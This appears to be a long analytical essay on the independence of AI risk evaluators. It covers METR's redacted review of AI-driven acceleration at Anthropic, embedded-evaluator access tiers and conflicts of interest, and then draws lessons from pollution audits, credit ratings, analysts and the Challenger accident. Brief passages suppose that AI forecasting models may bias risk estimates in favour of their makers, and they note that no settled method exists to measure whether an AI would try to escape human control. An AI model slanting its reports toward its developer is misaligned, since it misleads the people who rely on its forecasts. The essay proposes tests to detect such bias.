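Anthropic's next risk report, from August, also had a public and a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators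 implied a factor of 1.97.

"Less than two" and "about two" can both describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions. According to KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

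METR was therefore willing to contradict Anthropic publicly, even though it depended on the company for access. It may still have softened its wording elsewhere, and in May it had admitted to doing so. Anthropic had more influence over what evidence readers could see than over what METR said.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published the August review alongside a much larger study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and counts of the code that the company and some of its research teams produced. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

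METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks are easier to measure than open-ended ones. The main evidence that METR could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of test scores.

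Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how much the estimate depends on the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds the figures from Anthropic's staff and from the system card (technical description) of its Haiku 5.5 model.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
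| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| Staff polls about their own work | up to 12 times |

METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence. Employees answered them with little effort, and a person who works faster does not speed up the company by the same amount. The figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's older models scoring below their real abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or to the company tuning its models to tests less than its rivals do.

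METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, AI provides 0.8 of the extra 1, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. METR was very uncertain about the 80% estimate, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

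### What readers had to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

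Besides the redactions, Anthropic withheld some relevant information from METR itself because it was too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about the subject. Their help probably improved the study, but it also let Anthropic employees influence which evidence METR noticed and how METR interpreted it.

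Outsiders can check only the weakest part of the case for a lasting acceleration in AI progress. Test scores for released models are public, but thezvi points out that they are compatible with a one-off jump in ability when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation becomes hard to defend only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Anthropic controls access to those models, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores that the case depends on.

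Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

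The second reason is plausible. If a training method has doubled Anthropic's speed, describing it could help every competitor. But a company with worse motives could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the difference without seeing what it removed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and the speed and danger of its progress could both affect the price.

Some of the redacted evidence will become less sensitive over time. METR could publish a hash of the full report now, as the virologist did with her sealed forecast, and release the text once the methods are out of date. Anyone could then confirm that METR had not changed the text. This would not help people who have to make decisions this year, and Anthropic would still have to agree to the release.

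### How the findings compared with outside expectations

Most outside expectations had been lower than METR's estimate. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If the estimate of about a twofold speedup is right, Greenblatt and METR's team underestimated AI progress, like the superforecasters and experts who had underestimated AI test scores.

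The developers' own figures were closer. The system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This supports the view that outsiders without access can underestimate progress because they see only released models. But Anthropic's August report leaned towards the lower end of the company's private estimates, so outsiders could not have corrected their forecasts simply by adopting its public wording.

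Some people changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, as writing that the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 "after all". Earlier in the year, he and his colleagues had moved the arrival of superintelligence in the scenario to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Mother Jones describes METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind the recent warnings, though other evidence may have contributed to the change in forecasts.

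By contrast, OpenAI soon published research that found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Its staff nevertheless found AI assistance very valuable. Mother Jones considers OpenAI's data richer than what Anthropic allowed METR to publish. But OpenAI was assessing itself and could choose which data to release.

Both findings can be right. Anthropic may have found better ways to use AI in research, or it may have started from an unusually low rate, as METR acknowledged. The lower figure for all developers also fits a modest acceleration across the industry. Forecasters should treat METR's estimate as evidence about one company and use a wider range for other developers, including little or no acceleration.

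### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish described METR's study of research speed, which had begun earlier, as separate from this promise. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

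Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and may demand only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Readers would then know that the two disagree, but could not judge who is right.

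The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish, so SecureBio could gain from a review that Anthropic likes. SecureBio may still be completely honest, but the arrangement would be safer if Anthropic had set the conditions for moving up a tier before the review began.

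The terms came out of a dispute over who controls publication. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks later said Anthropic had become more open. METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments on time and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

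Anthropic chooses its embedded evaluators and grants their access voluntarily. It has compared them to bank examiners, but bank examiners get their powers from governments. Several laws and agreements that would require independent audits are taking shape. Until they apply, a developer can end such an arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

Even with secure access, evaluators may lack a clear standard to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks outside researchers need to see the evidence so that they can develop standards. This strengthens the case against broad redactions, because a private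 verdict from METR doesn't give other scientists the data they need to improve its methods.

### Jobs, shares and friendships

During METR's study at Anthropic, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR disclosed the offer in the report. According to Mother Jones, METR has since changed its conflict of interest policy, so a researcher in the same position would now have to withdraw from the project. METR also stated that none of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time.

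The new rule removes the temptation to please a company while considering its offer, but it doesn't cover a researcher who hopes to get one. METR can forbid its staff to hold shares and require them to disclose offers, but it can't monitor their hopes, so a researcher might soften a report without ever having anything to disclose. The temptation is greatest for the specialists whom developers most want to hire.

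Friendships and marriages are even harder to regulate in such a small field. Mother Jones notes that METR disclosed in May that some people who work for it are socially close to developers' staff. The magazine gives the example of Cotra, who works at METR and is married to Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI, whose models METR tests. There is no evidence that this has influenced a METR report, but it is a good reason for METR to state in each assessment who worked on it and what ties they have to developers.

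Former employees of AI companies often know a lot about the risks, but a company can try to control what they say. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

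Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and removed the term from its exit papers. Kokotajlo could then publish *AI 2027* without the threat of losing his shares.

An agreement not to criticize a developer distorts public debate most when outsiders don't know about it. Suppose ten people leave a developer, and five of them are worried about its conduct. If those five sign and stay silent while two of the others praise the company, outsiders will hear only praise and may conclude that insiders are content. The OpenAI agreements also required people to keep the terms secret, so outsiders had no reason to suspect that an agreement was keeping former employees silent.

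Without the threat, a former employee can criticise the company freely, but one who keeps shares still loses money if the criticism lowers the company's value. Readers therefore need to know about a forecaster's shares as well as their contracts, and forecasters who have sold their shares can help by saying so.

### Forecasts by the developers' own models

Even an organisation that controls its own staff and money may rely on developers' models. In METR's study, Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's models helped to analyse how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's researchers could check the calculations, so this is probably a minor problem. Developers' models have more influence over the Automated AI Risk Outlook, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, because the models produce its forecasts.

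When the dashboard launched, its four models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so replacing one model can change it a lot. If OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a model that forecast 2%, the median would fall to between 3.25% and 4% without any change in the world.

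The fivefold range could come from training, from how each model weighs arguments, or from chance variation between runs, so it does not reveal a bias on its own. If Anthropic had trained its models to repeat its executives' public fears, Opus 5 would be unlikely to have the lowest figure. The median is also three times the expert panel's 2%, which would be unlikely if both companies had trained their models to reassure people. But neither comparison rules out a smaller bias, and the panel's estimate could be too low.

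The institute could test whether models favour their makers without waiting for any outcome. It would ask every model the same questions about each developer, such as the chance that one of its systems will cause $1 billion in damage within two years. The answers might look like this:

| Forecasting model | Risk from an Anthropic system | Risk from an OpenAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 4% | 7% |
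| OpenAI's | 5% | 5% |

Anthropic might really be safer, so the first row proves nothing by itself. But if the models have the same information, they should agree on how much safer it is. Here Anthropic's model sees a gap of three percentage points and OpenAI's model sees none, so at least one of them may be favouring its maker. One such table could be a coincidence. If the disagreement typically varied by ten points from question to question, it would take about 69 independent questions to detect an average of three points reliably:

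n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 10² / 3² ≈ 69.

This test would miss a bias that all the developers' models share. Both companies benefit if the public thinks that AI in general is safe enough to use, and both train their models on many of the same texts. To look for such a bias, the institute could check whether the models underestimate the chance of AI accidents more than the chance of equally common accidents in other fields. Suppose events that the models give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time in aviation and medicine but 10% of the time with AI. That would be evidence of a bias about AI, though establishing it would take hundreds of resolved questions.

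The institute should also keep forecasting with old models when new ones arrive. If the old and new versions of a model receive the same information in the same week and the new one gives a lower risk estimate, the difference comes from the model, not the news. Developers can prevent this comparison by withdrawing the old model. The dashboard could include some open-weight models, which no company could withdraw because anyone can download and keep their files, although AI developers trained those models too.

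## What have other industries learned about who pays the assessor?

Anthropic chose Accenture as its embedded evaluator and pays for the evaluation. Factories and bond issuers have also long hired their own assessors, and economists have measured how this affects the results. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Credit ratings and stock recommendations are closer to AI risk forecasts because they are about the future, but nobody assigned the payers at random, so other causes are harder to rule out.

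### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. From the start, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose theirs. These safeguards did little in practice. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200, far less than it cost to take the measurements.

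They worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random for the new system, and the others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
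3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were under the two systems.

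| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

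The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator focused on the worst violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings.

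### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment shows that the whole package made auditors more honest, but not how much random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks each contributed. Every plant in the new system got all four at once, and there were too few plants to test each part separately.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

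Accuracy pay started a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence about its separate effect. When it began, auditors' readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system, with no such rise in the old one. But every auditor in the new system started getting accuracy pay at the same time, so another change at the turn of the year could have contributed.

Paying for accuracy would probably not have been enough on its own to keep auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost about $520 per plant. An honest auditor paid the top rate would keep $530 after that expense, while one who invented the readings and was paid the lowest rate could keep up to $700. The auditors who did the work may also have feared losing future assignments or their certificates, because the back-checks made those losses more likely for anyone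 who cheated.

The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges that checked them. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether an industry would agree to pay into one. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water.

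### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A credit rating grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, so it is a kind of forecast. Investors once paid the agencies for these ratings. Moody's began charging the bonds' issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to study how the payer affects ratings, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If the economy had made bonds safer or riskier, both agencies' ratings should have changed.

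While only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

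S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. S&P might have been correcting earlier strictness rather than becoming less accurate, but a general correction should also have raised the ratings of safer bonds with low fees.

The conflict of interest drew much more attention after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015) reports that the vast majority of these securities got the top rating, AAA, and that 90% of those rated in 2006 and 2007 later fell below investment grade. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Al Franken, then a US senator, described this practice in the speech *Credit Rating Agencies* (Franken, 2013). He also quoted an e-mail in which an S&P official hoped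 that "we are all wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" gave way.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, nevertheless defends the issuer-pays system, pointing out that even among these mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. So the agencies could rank securities by risk, but like Cara, they could still be badly calibrated. An investor who bought AAA securities because they had rarely defaulted in the past also needed the agencies to be right about the level of risk.

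S&P's defence in court shows that a claim of independence may mean little. When the US Justice Department sued it for falsely describing its ratings as objective and independent, S&P cited an earlier ruling that such statements were "mere puffery", meaning advertising that no reasonable person would rely on. According to Franken, the judge called this argument "deeply and unavoidably troubling" and let the case go ahead.

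### Ratings that investors pay for

Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, gets its money from investors. Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to rate it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk. Markets also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, according to the CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014). A rival with a different source of income may therefore improve an assessor that the issuer still pays.

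Egan-Jones chose which companies to rate and when to start, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's. It might have started to cover companies when investors grew worried about them, and S&P might have watched those companies more closely for the same reason. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* adds some support for the idea that Egan-Jones's coverage had an effect. After Egan-Jones began to rate a company, that company's managers volunteered more bad news, especially if they had strong reasons to hide it.

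Investor-paid ratings are not consistently better than issuer-paid ones. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but was also more likely to reverse its changes. Because the comparison included only one investor-paid agency, the results may reflect the skill of the individual agencies as much as who paid them.

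Investors can also want a wrong rating, because anyone who already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that on at least three occasions, Egan-Jones's founder and main analyst learned whether a client stood to gain from a rise or a fall in a company's value. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Such upgrades suit investors whose capital requirements are lower for highly rated bonds, because they can earn the higher interest without setting aside extra capital.

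It is also hard to charge for a rating that anyone can repeat. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $1,000 to each of 500 investors, or $500,000 in total. If 450 of them wait to hear it from someone else, the agency earns only $50,000 and has to stop. In the mathematical model in Bongaerts (2019), *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, investor-paid ratings are more accurate, but free-riding helps prevent them from taking over the market. Investor-paid ratings even waste money overall in the model, because two agencies do the same work.

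More competition between agencies that issuers pay is unlikely to help either. *Ratings Reform* (2014) argues that it would probably inflate ratings further. An issuer choosing among ten agencies is more likely to find a lenient one than an issuer choosing among three. Egan-Jones could put pressure on S&P without giving issuers another agency to hire.

### The plan to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a system with some features of the Gujarat experiment. Franken and a Republican colleague, Roger Wicker, proposed that a board choose which agency gave each new structured finance product, such as a bundle of mortgages, its first rating. Most of the board's members would come from investors such as pension funds and university endowments, and the rest from banks, rating agencies and universities. The board would consider an agency's capacity and expertise and, once enough data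 existed, its track record, so agencies with accurate ratings would then win more business.

The plan had no equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat, because the accuracy of a rating takes years to judge. The board would have had to assign work for a long time before it had much of a record of the agencies' accuracy. New agencies would also have had trouble building a record. According to Franken, three agencies issued about 91% of structured finance ratings at the end of 2011. Dyess suggests a fund to help smaller agencies gain experience. He expects the board to create new conflicts of interest but still prefers it to letting issuers choose their agencies.

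Congress weakened the plan in the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the crisis. The text, in the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the idea first. The SEC then had to introduce the Senate's system unless it decided that another would serve the public better. Dyess blames an outcry from the rating industry for the change.

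The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) came out five months after the deadline, and the commissioners expressed no view on it. The staff identified several problems with the plan. An issuer could still hire another agency to publish a more flattering rating alongside the assigned one. Some agencies might refuse to take part, and the market might change little. At a public meeting in May 2013, S&P's representative argued that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital.

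The meeting also discussed a cheaper alternative, which required issuers to share their data so that other agencies could publish ratings nobody had paid for. By the time of the staff's report, this programme had produced only one or two ratings. One SEC commissioner, Troy Paredes, pointed out that a harsh unpaid rating might be a poor way to win business from issuers. The New Republic's *Rating Agency Regulations* reports that the SEC's new rules for the agencies in 2014 did not include assignment. Assignment failed because the law let the SEC choose something else, the agencies had years to argue against it, and its supporters had no trial like Gujarat's to answer the practical objections.

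### Stock analysts

Many stock analysts work for investment banks, which also earn fees from companies by underwriting (organising and selling) their new shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), by Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, compared "buy" recommendations from analysts at the underwriting bank with those from analysts elsewhere, for companies that joined the US stock market in 1990 and 1991. The shares that underwriters' analysts recommended later performed worse. Some of these analysts may have sincerely overrated companies their bank had chosen to work with, but investors who followed their advice still got worse results.

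*Analyzing the Analysts*, a 2003 paper by Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik, tracked the careers of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers also had better prospects. When analysts covered companies that their own employer had underwritten, optimism mattered more to their careers and accuracy mattered less. An employer can therefore bias forecasts through whom it hires or promotes, without asking for a particular number.

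In April 2003, ten large investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their research had misled investors. They had to separate analysts' pay from investment banking and spend $432.5 million over five years on independent research for their customers. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, a 2009 paper by Ohad Kadan and three colleagues, found that analysts at underwriting banks were no longer more likely than others to make optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to make pessimistic ones. It also found that recommendations became less informative overall. Other new rules took effect at about the same time, so the settlement may not explain all of these changes. The requirement to buy independent research was temporary, so independent firms could not count on the income after it ended.

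### Assessors who profit from finding fault

Short sellers have the opposite incentive to an assessor paid by the company. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply, so they earn money by finding problems that other investors have missed. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou tested whether they succeed by studying American companies that regulators later penalised for misstating their accounts. Short selling of these companies' shares rose steadily during the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more when the misconduct was severe.

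Critics accuse short sellers of spreading alarm for profit. A short seller profits when the share price falls, and a false accusation can keep the price down long enough for the seller to buy the shares back. The law professor Joshua Mitts found signs of this in *Short and Distort*, a study of 1,720 pseudonymous online attacks on companies. On average, the share price fell after an attack and then recovered. Mitts argues that pseudonyms make such manipulation easier, because an author who has lost readers' trust can start again under another name. A forecaster who keeps several registers and reveals only one can similarly avoid being judged on a bad record.

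Many people who expose wrongdoing have no financial stake in doing so. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), traced who had uncovered frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It attributed about 17% of detections to employees, 13% to the media and 13% to regulators other than the SEC. Auditors accounted for about 10% and the SEC for about 7%, although finding such problems is part of their job.

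American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers. This often applies in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees uncovered about 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage people with inside knowledge to come forward.

### What transfers to forecasting

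An AI evaluator can work under much the same system as a pollution auditor. Both measure something that exists now, so a second body can repeat some of the tests if the developer keeps the same model available. It cannot check a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 in this way.

Auditing also provides much more feedback than forecasting AI risk. An audit team in Gujarat could cover 15 plants a year, with three visits to each. If it measured eight pollutants each time, it would produce 360 readings, and the colleges would repeat about 72 of them. Someone who forecasts each year whether AI will cause a billion-dollar accident gets one outcome a year, and it will usually be No.

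A sponsor could use random assignment, a central pool and a flat fee for forecasts over any time horizon, because none of them depends on the outcome. They would remove the reward for pleasing a developer, but a forecaster with a guaranteed fee would have no reason to work hard and could spend an hour on a question that needs a month. Duflo and colleagues expected that unmonitored auditors would likewise have kept the higher fee and reported much as before.

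A sponsor can check some of the forecaster's work without waiting for the outcome. A reviewer could confirm that the sources exist and that the forecaster described them accurately, repeat the calculations, and ask a second forecaster to answer the same question from the same evidence. This would catch carelessness and some dishonesty. But as with reciprocal scoring, two forecasters may agree only because they share a mistake.

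The credit rating studies suggest that a forecaster with a different source of income could be useful even if she is no more accurate than her rivals. If a forecaster paid by developers estimates a 1% risk and one paid by insurers estimates 5%, readers have a reason to ask both for their evidence. Insurers have their own interests, though, since a higher estimate might help them justify higher premiums. A published forecast would also have the free-rider problem that limits investor-paid ratings.

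Rewards for finding fault work best when someone already knows the answer. An employee may have proof that a company's accounts are false, for example. A reward could similarly lead an employee to reveal a test result that an AI developer had hidden, which forecasters could then use, but no employee knows the true probability of a catastrophe. A short seller would also earn the same profit from a fall in a developer's share price whether or not the alarm that caused it was justified.

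Better information also has to reach someone who will act on it. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced emissions mainly at plants that had reason to fear closure. A more honest forecast of AI risk would put little pressure on a developer if no regulator, insurer or customer acted on it.

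## What happened to independent warnings in other fields?

Some independent warnings in other fields came true and others did not, and official inquiries have often documented how the people who were warned responded. Readers can compare these cases by asking whether the warning was specific and had a deadline, what evidence the warner could see, who paid the warner, and how the people who were warned responded.

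| Warning | Deadline | Evidence | Employer or funder | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster engineers, 1986: cold could destroy the space shuttle | The next morning | Full test data | NASA's contractor | Managers overruled them |
| Harry Markopolos, from 2000: Bernard Madoff's fund is a fraud | None needed | Marketing sheets, public prices, hearsay | A rival investment firm | The regulator never checked the trades |
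| Raghuram Rajan, 2005: bankers' pay makes a crisis likelier | None | Public data | International Monetary Fund | Central bankers disagreed |
| Government seismologists, 2002: a great tsunami could strike off Fukushima | 30 years | Earthquake records | Japanese state | The plant's owner asked for more study |
| Lewis group, 1978: reactor risk is less certain than claimed | None | The full risk study | US nuclear regulator | The regulator withdrew its endorsement |
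| Climate modellers, 1970–2007: the world will warm | Projections by year | Mostly published science | Mostly governments | Slow and partial action |
| Paul Ehrlich, 1968: mass famine | The 1970s | Public data | Stanford University | Wide publicity |
| US health officials, 1976: a flu pandemic | Winter 1976–77 | All known cases | US government | Mass vaccination |
| Computer consultants, 1990s: date errors | 1 January 2000 | Their clients' software | Clients who bought repairs | Huge repair programmes |

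### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* says that NASA's working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

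Data supported the higher estimate. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

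Space shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which killed their crews. The chance of at least two such losses was about 39% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per mission, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle engineers disagreed among themselves, though retellings often set honest engineers against deluded managers. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure for the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The engines never destroyed a shuttle. If the consultant's upper figure had been right throughout the program, the chance of that happening would have been about 7%, so the most independent estimate was probably too high, unless later redesigns made the engines much safer.

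Feynman wrote his appendix after the accident, but engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned NASA the evening before the launch. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because the rubber seals in the booster joints might not work in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. NASA was Thiokol's customer, so the company had a reason to give the answer NASA wanted.

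Hot gas had damaged the seals on shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. In one case it eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which a test seal had failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The designers had not expected the beam to crack at all, so the depth of the crack didn't show how safe the bridge was.

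He found a similar decline in the rules for the engines. NASA had at first required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. For one set of turbine blades, it later certified a running time at which cracks had already appeared. Its officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Anyone forecasting "engine failures" would have had the same trouble as AI Digest's respondents when OpenAI changed its risk levels.

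NASA handled the shuttle's software much better than its boosters. A separate group tested each program as a demanding customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. It found only about six unexpected errors in all the programming. Both the software and the boosters came under the same agency, with the same source of money, so the way NASA organised the checking probably made much of the difference. Managers had nevertheless suggested cutting these tests to save money.

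### Madoff's fund

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money. Harry Markopolos, who managed investments like those Madoff claimed to make, at a Boston firm, first took his suspicions to the SEC, the financial regulator, in May 2000. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he told Congress that he had started with a one-page marketing sheet and needed less than four hours to prove mathematically that Madoff was a fraud.

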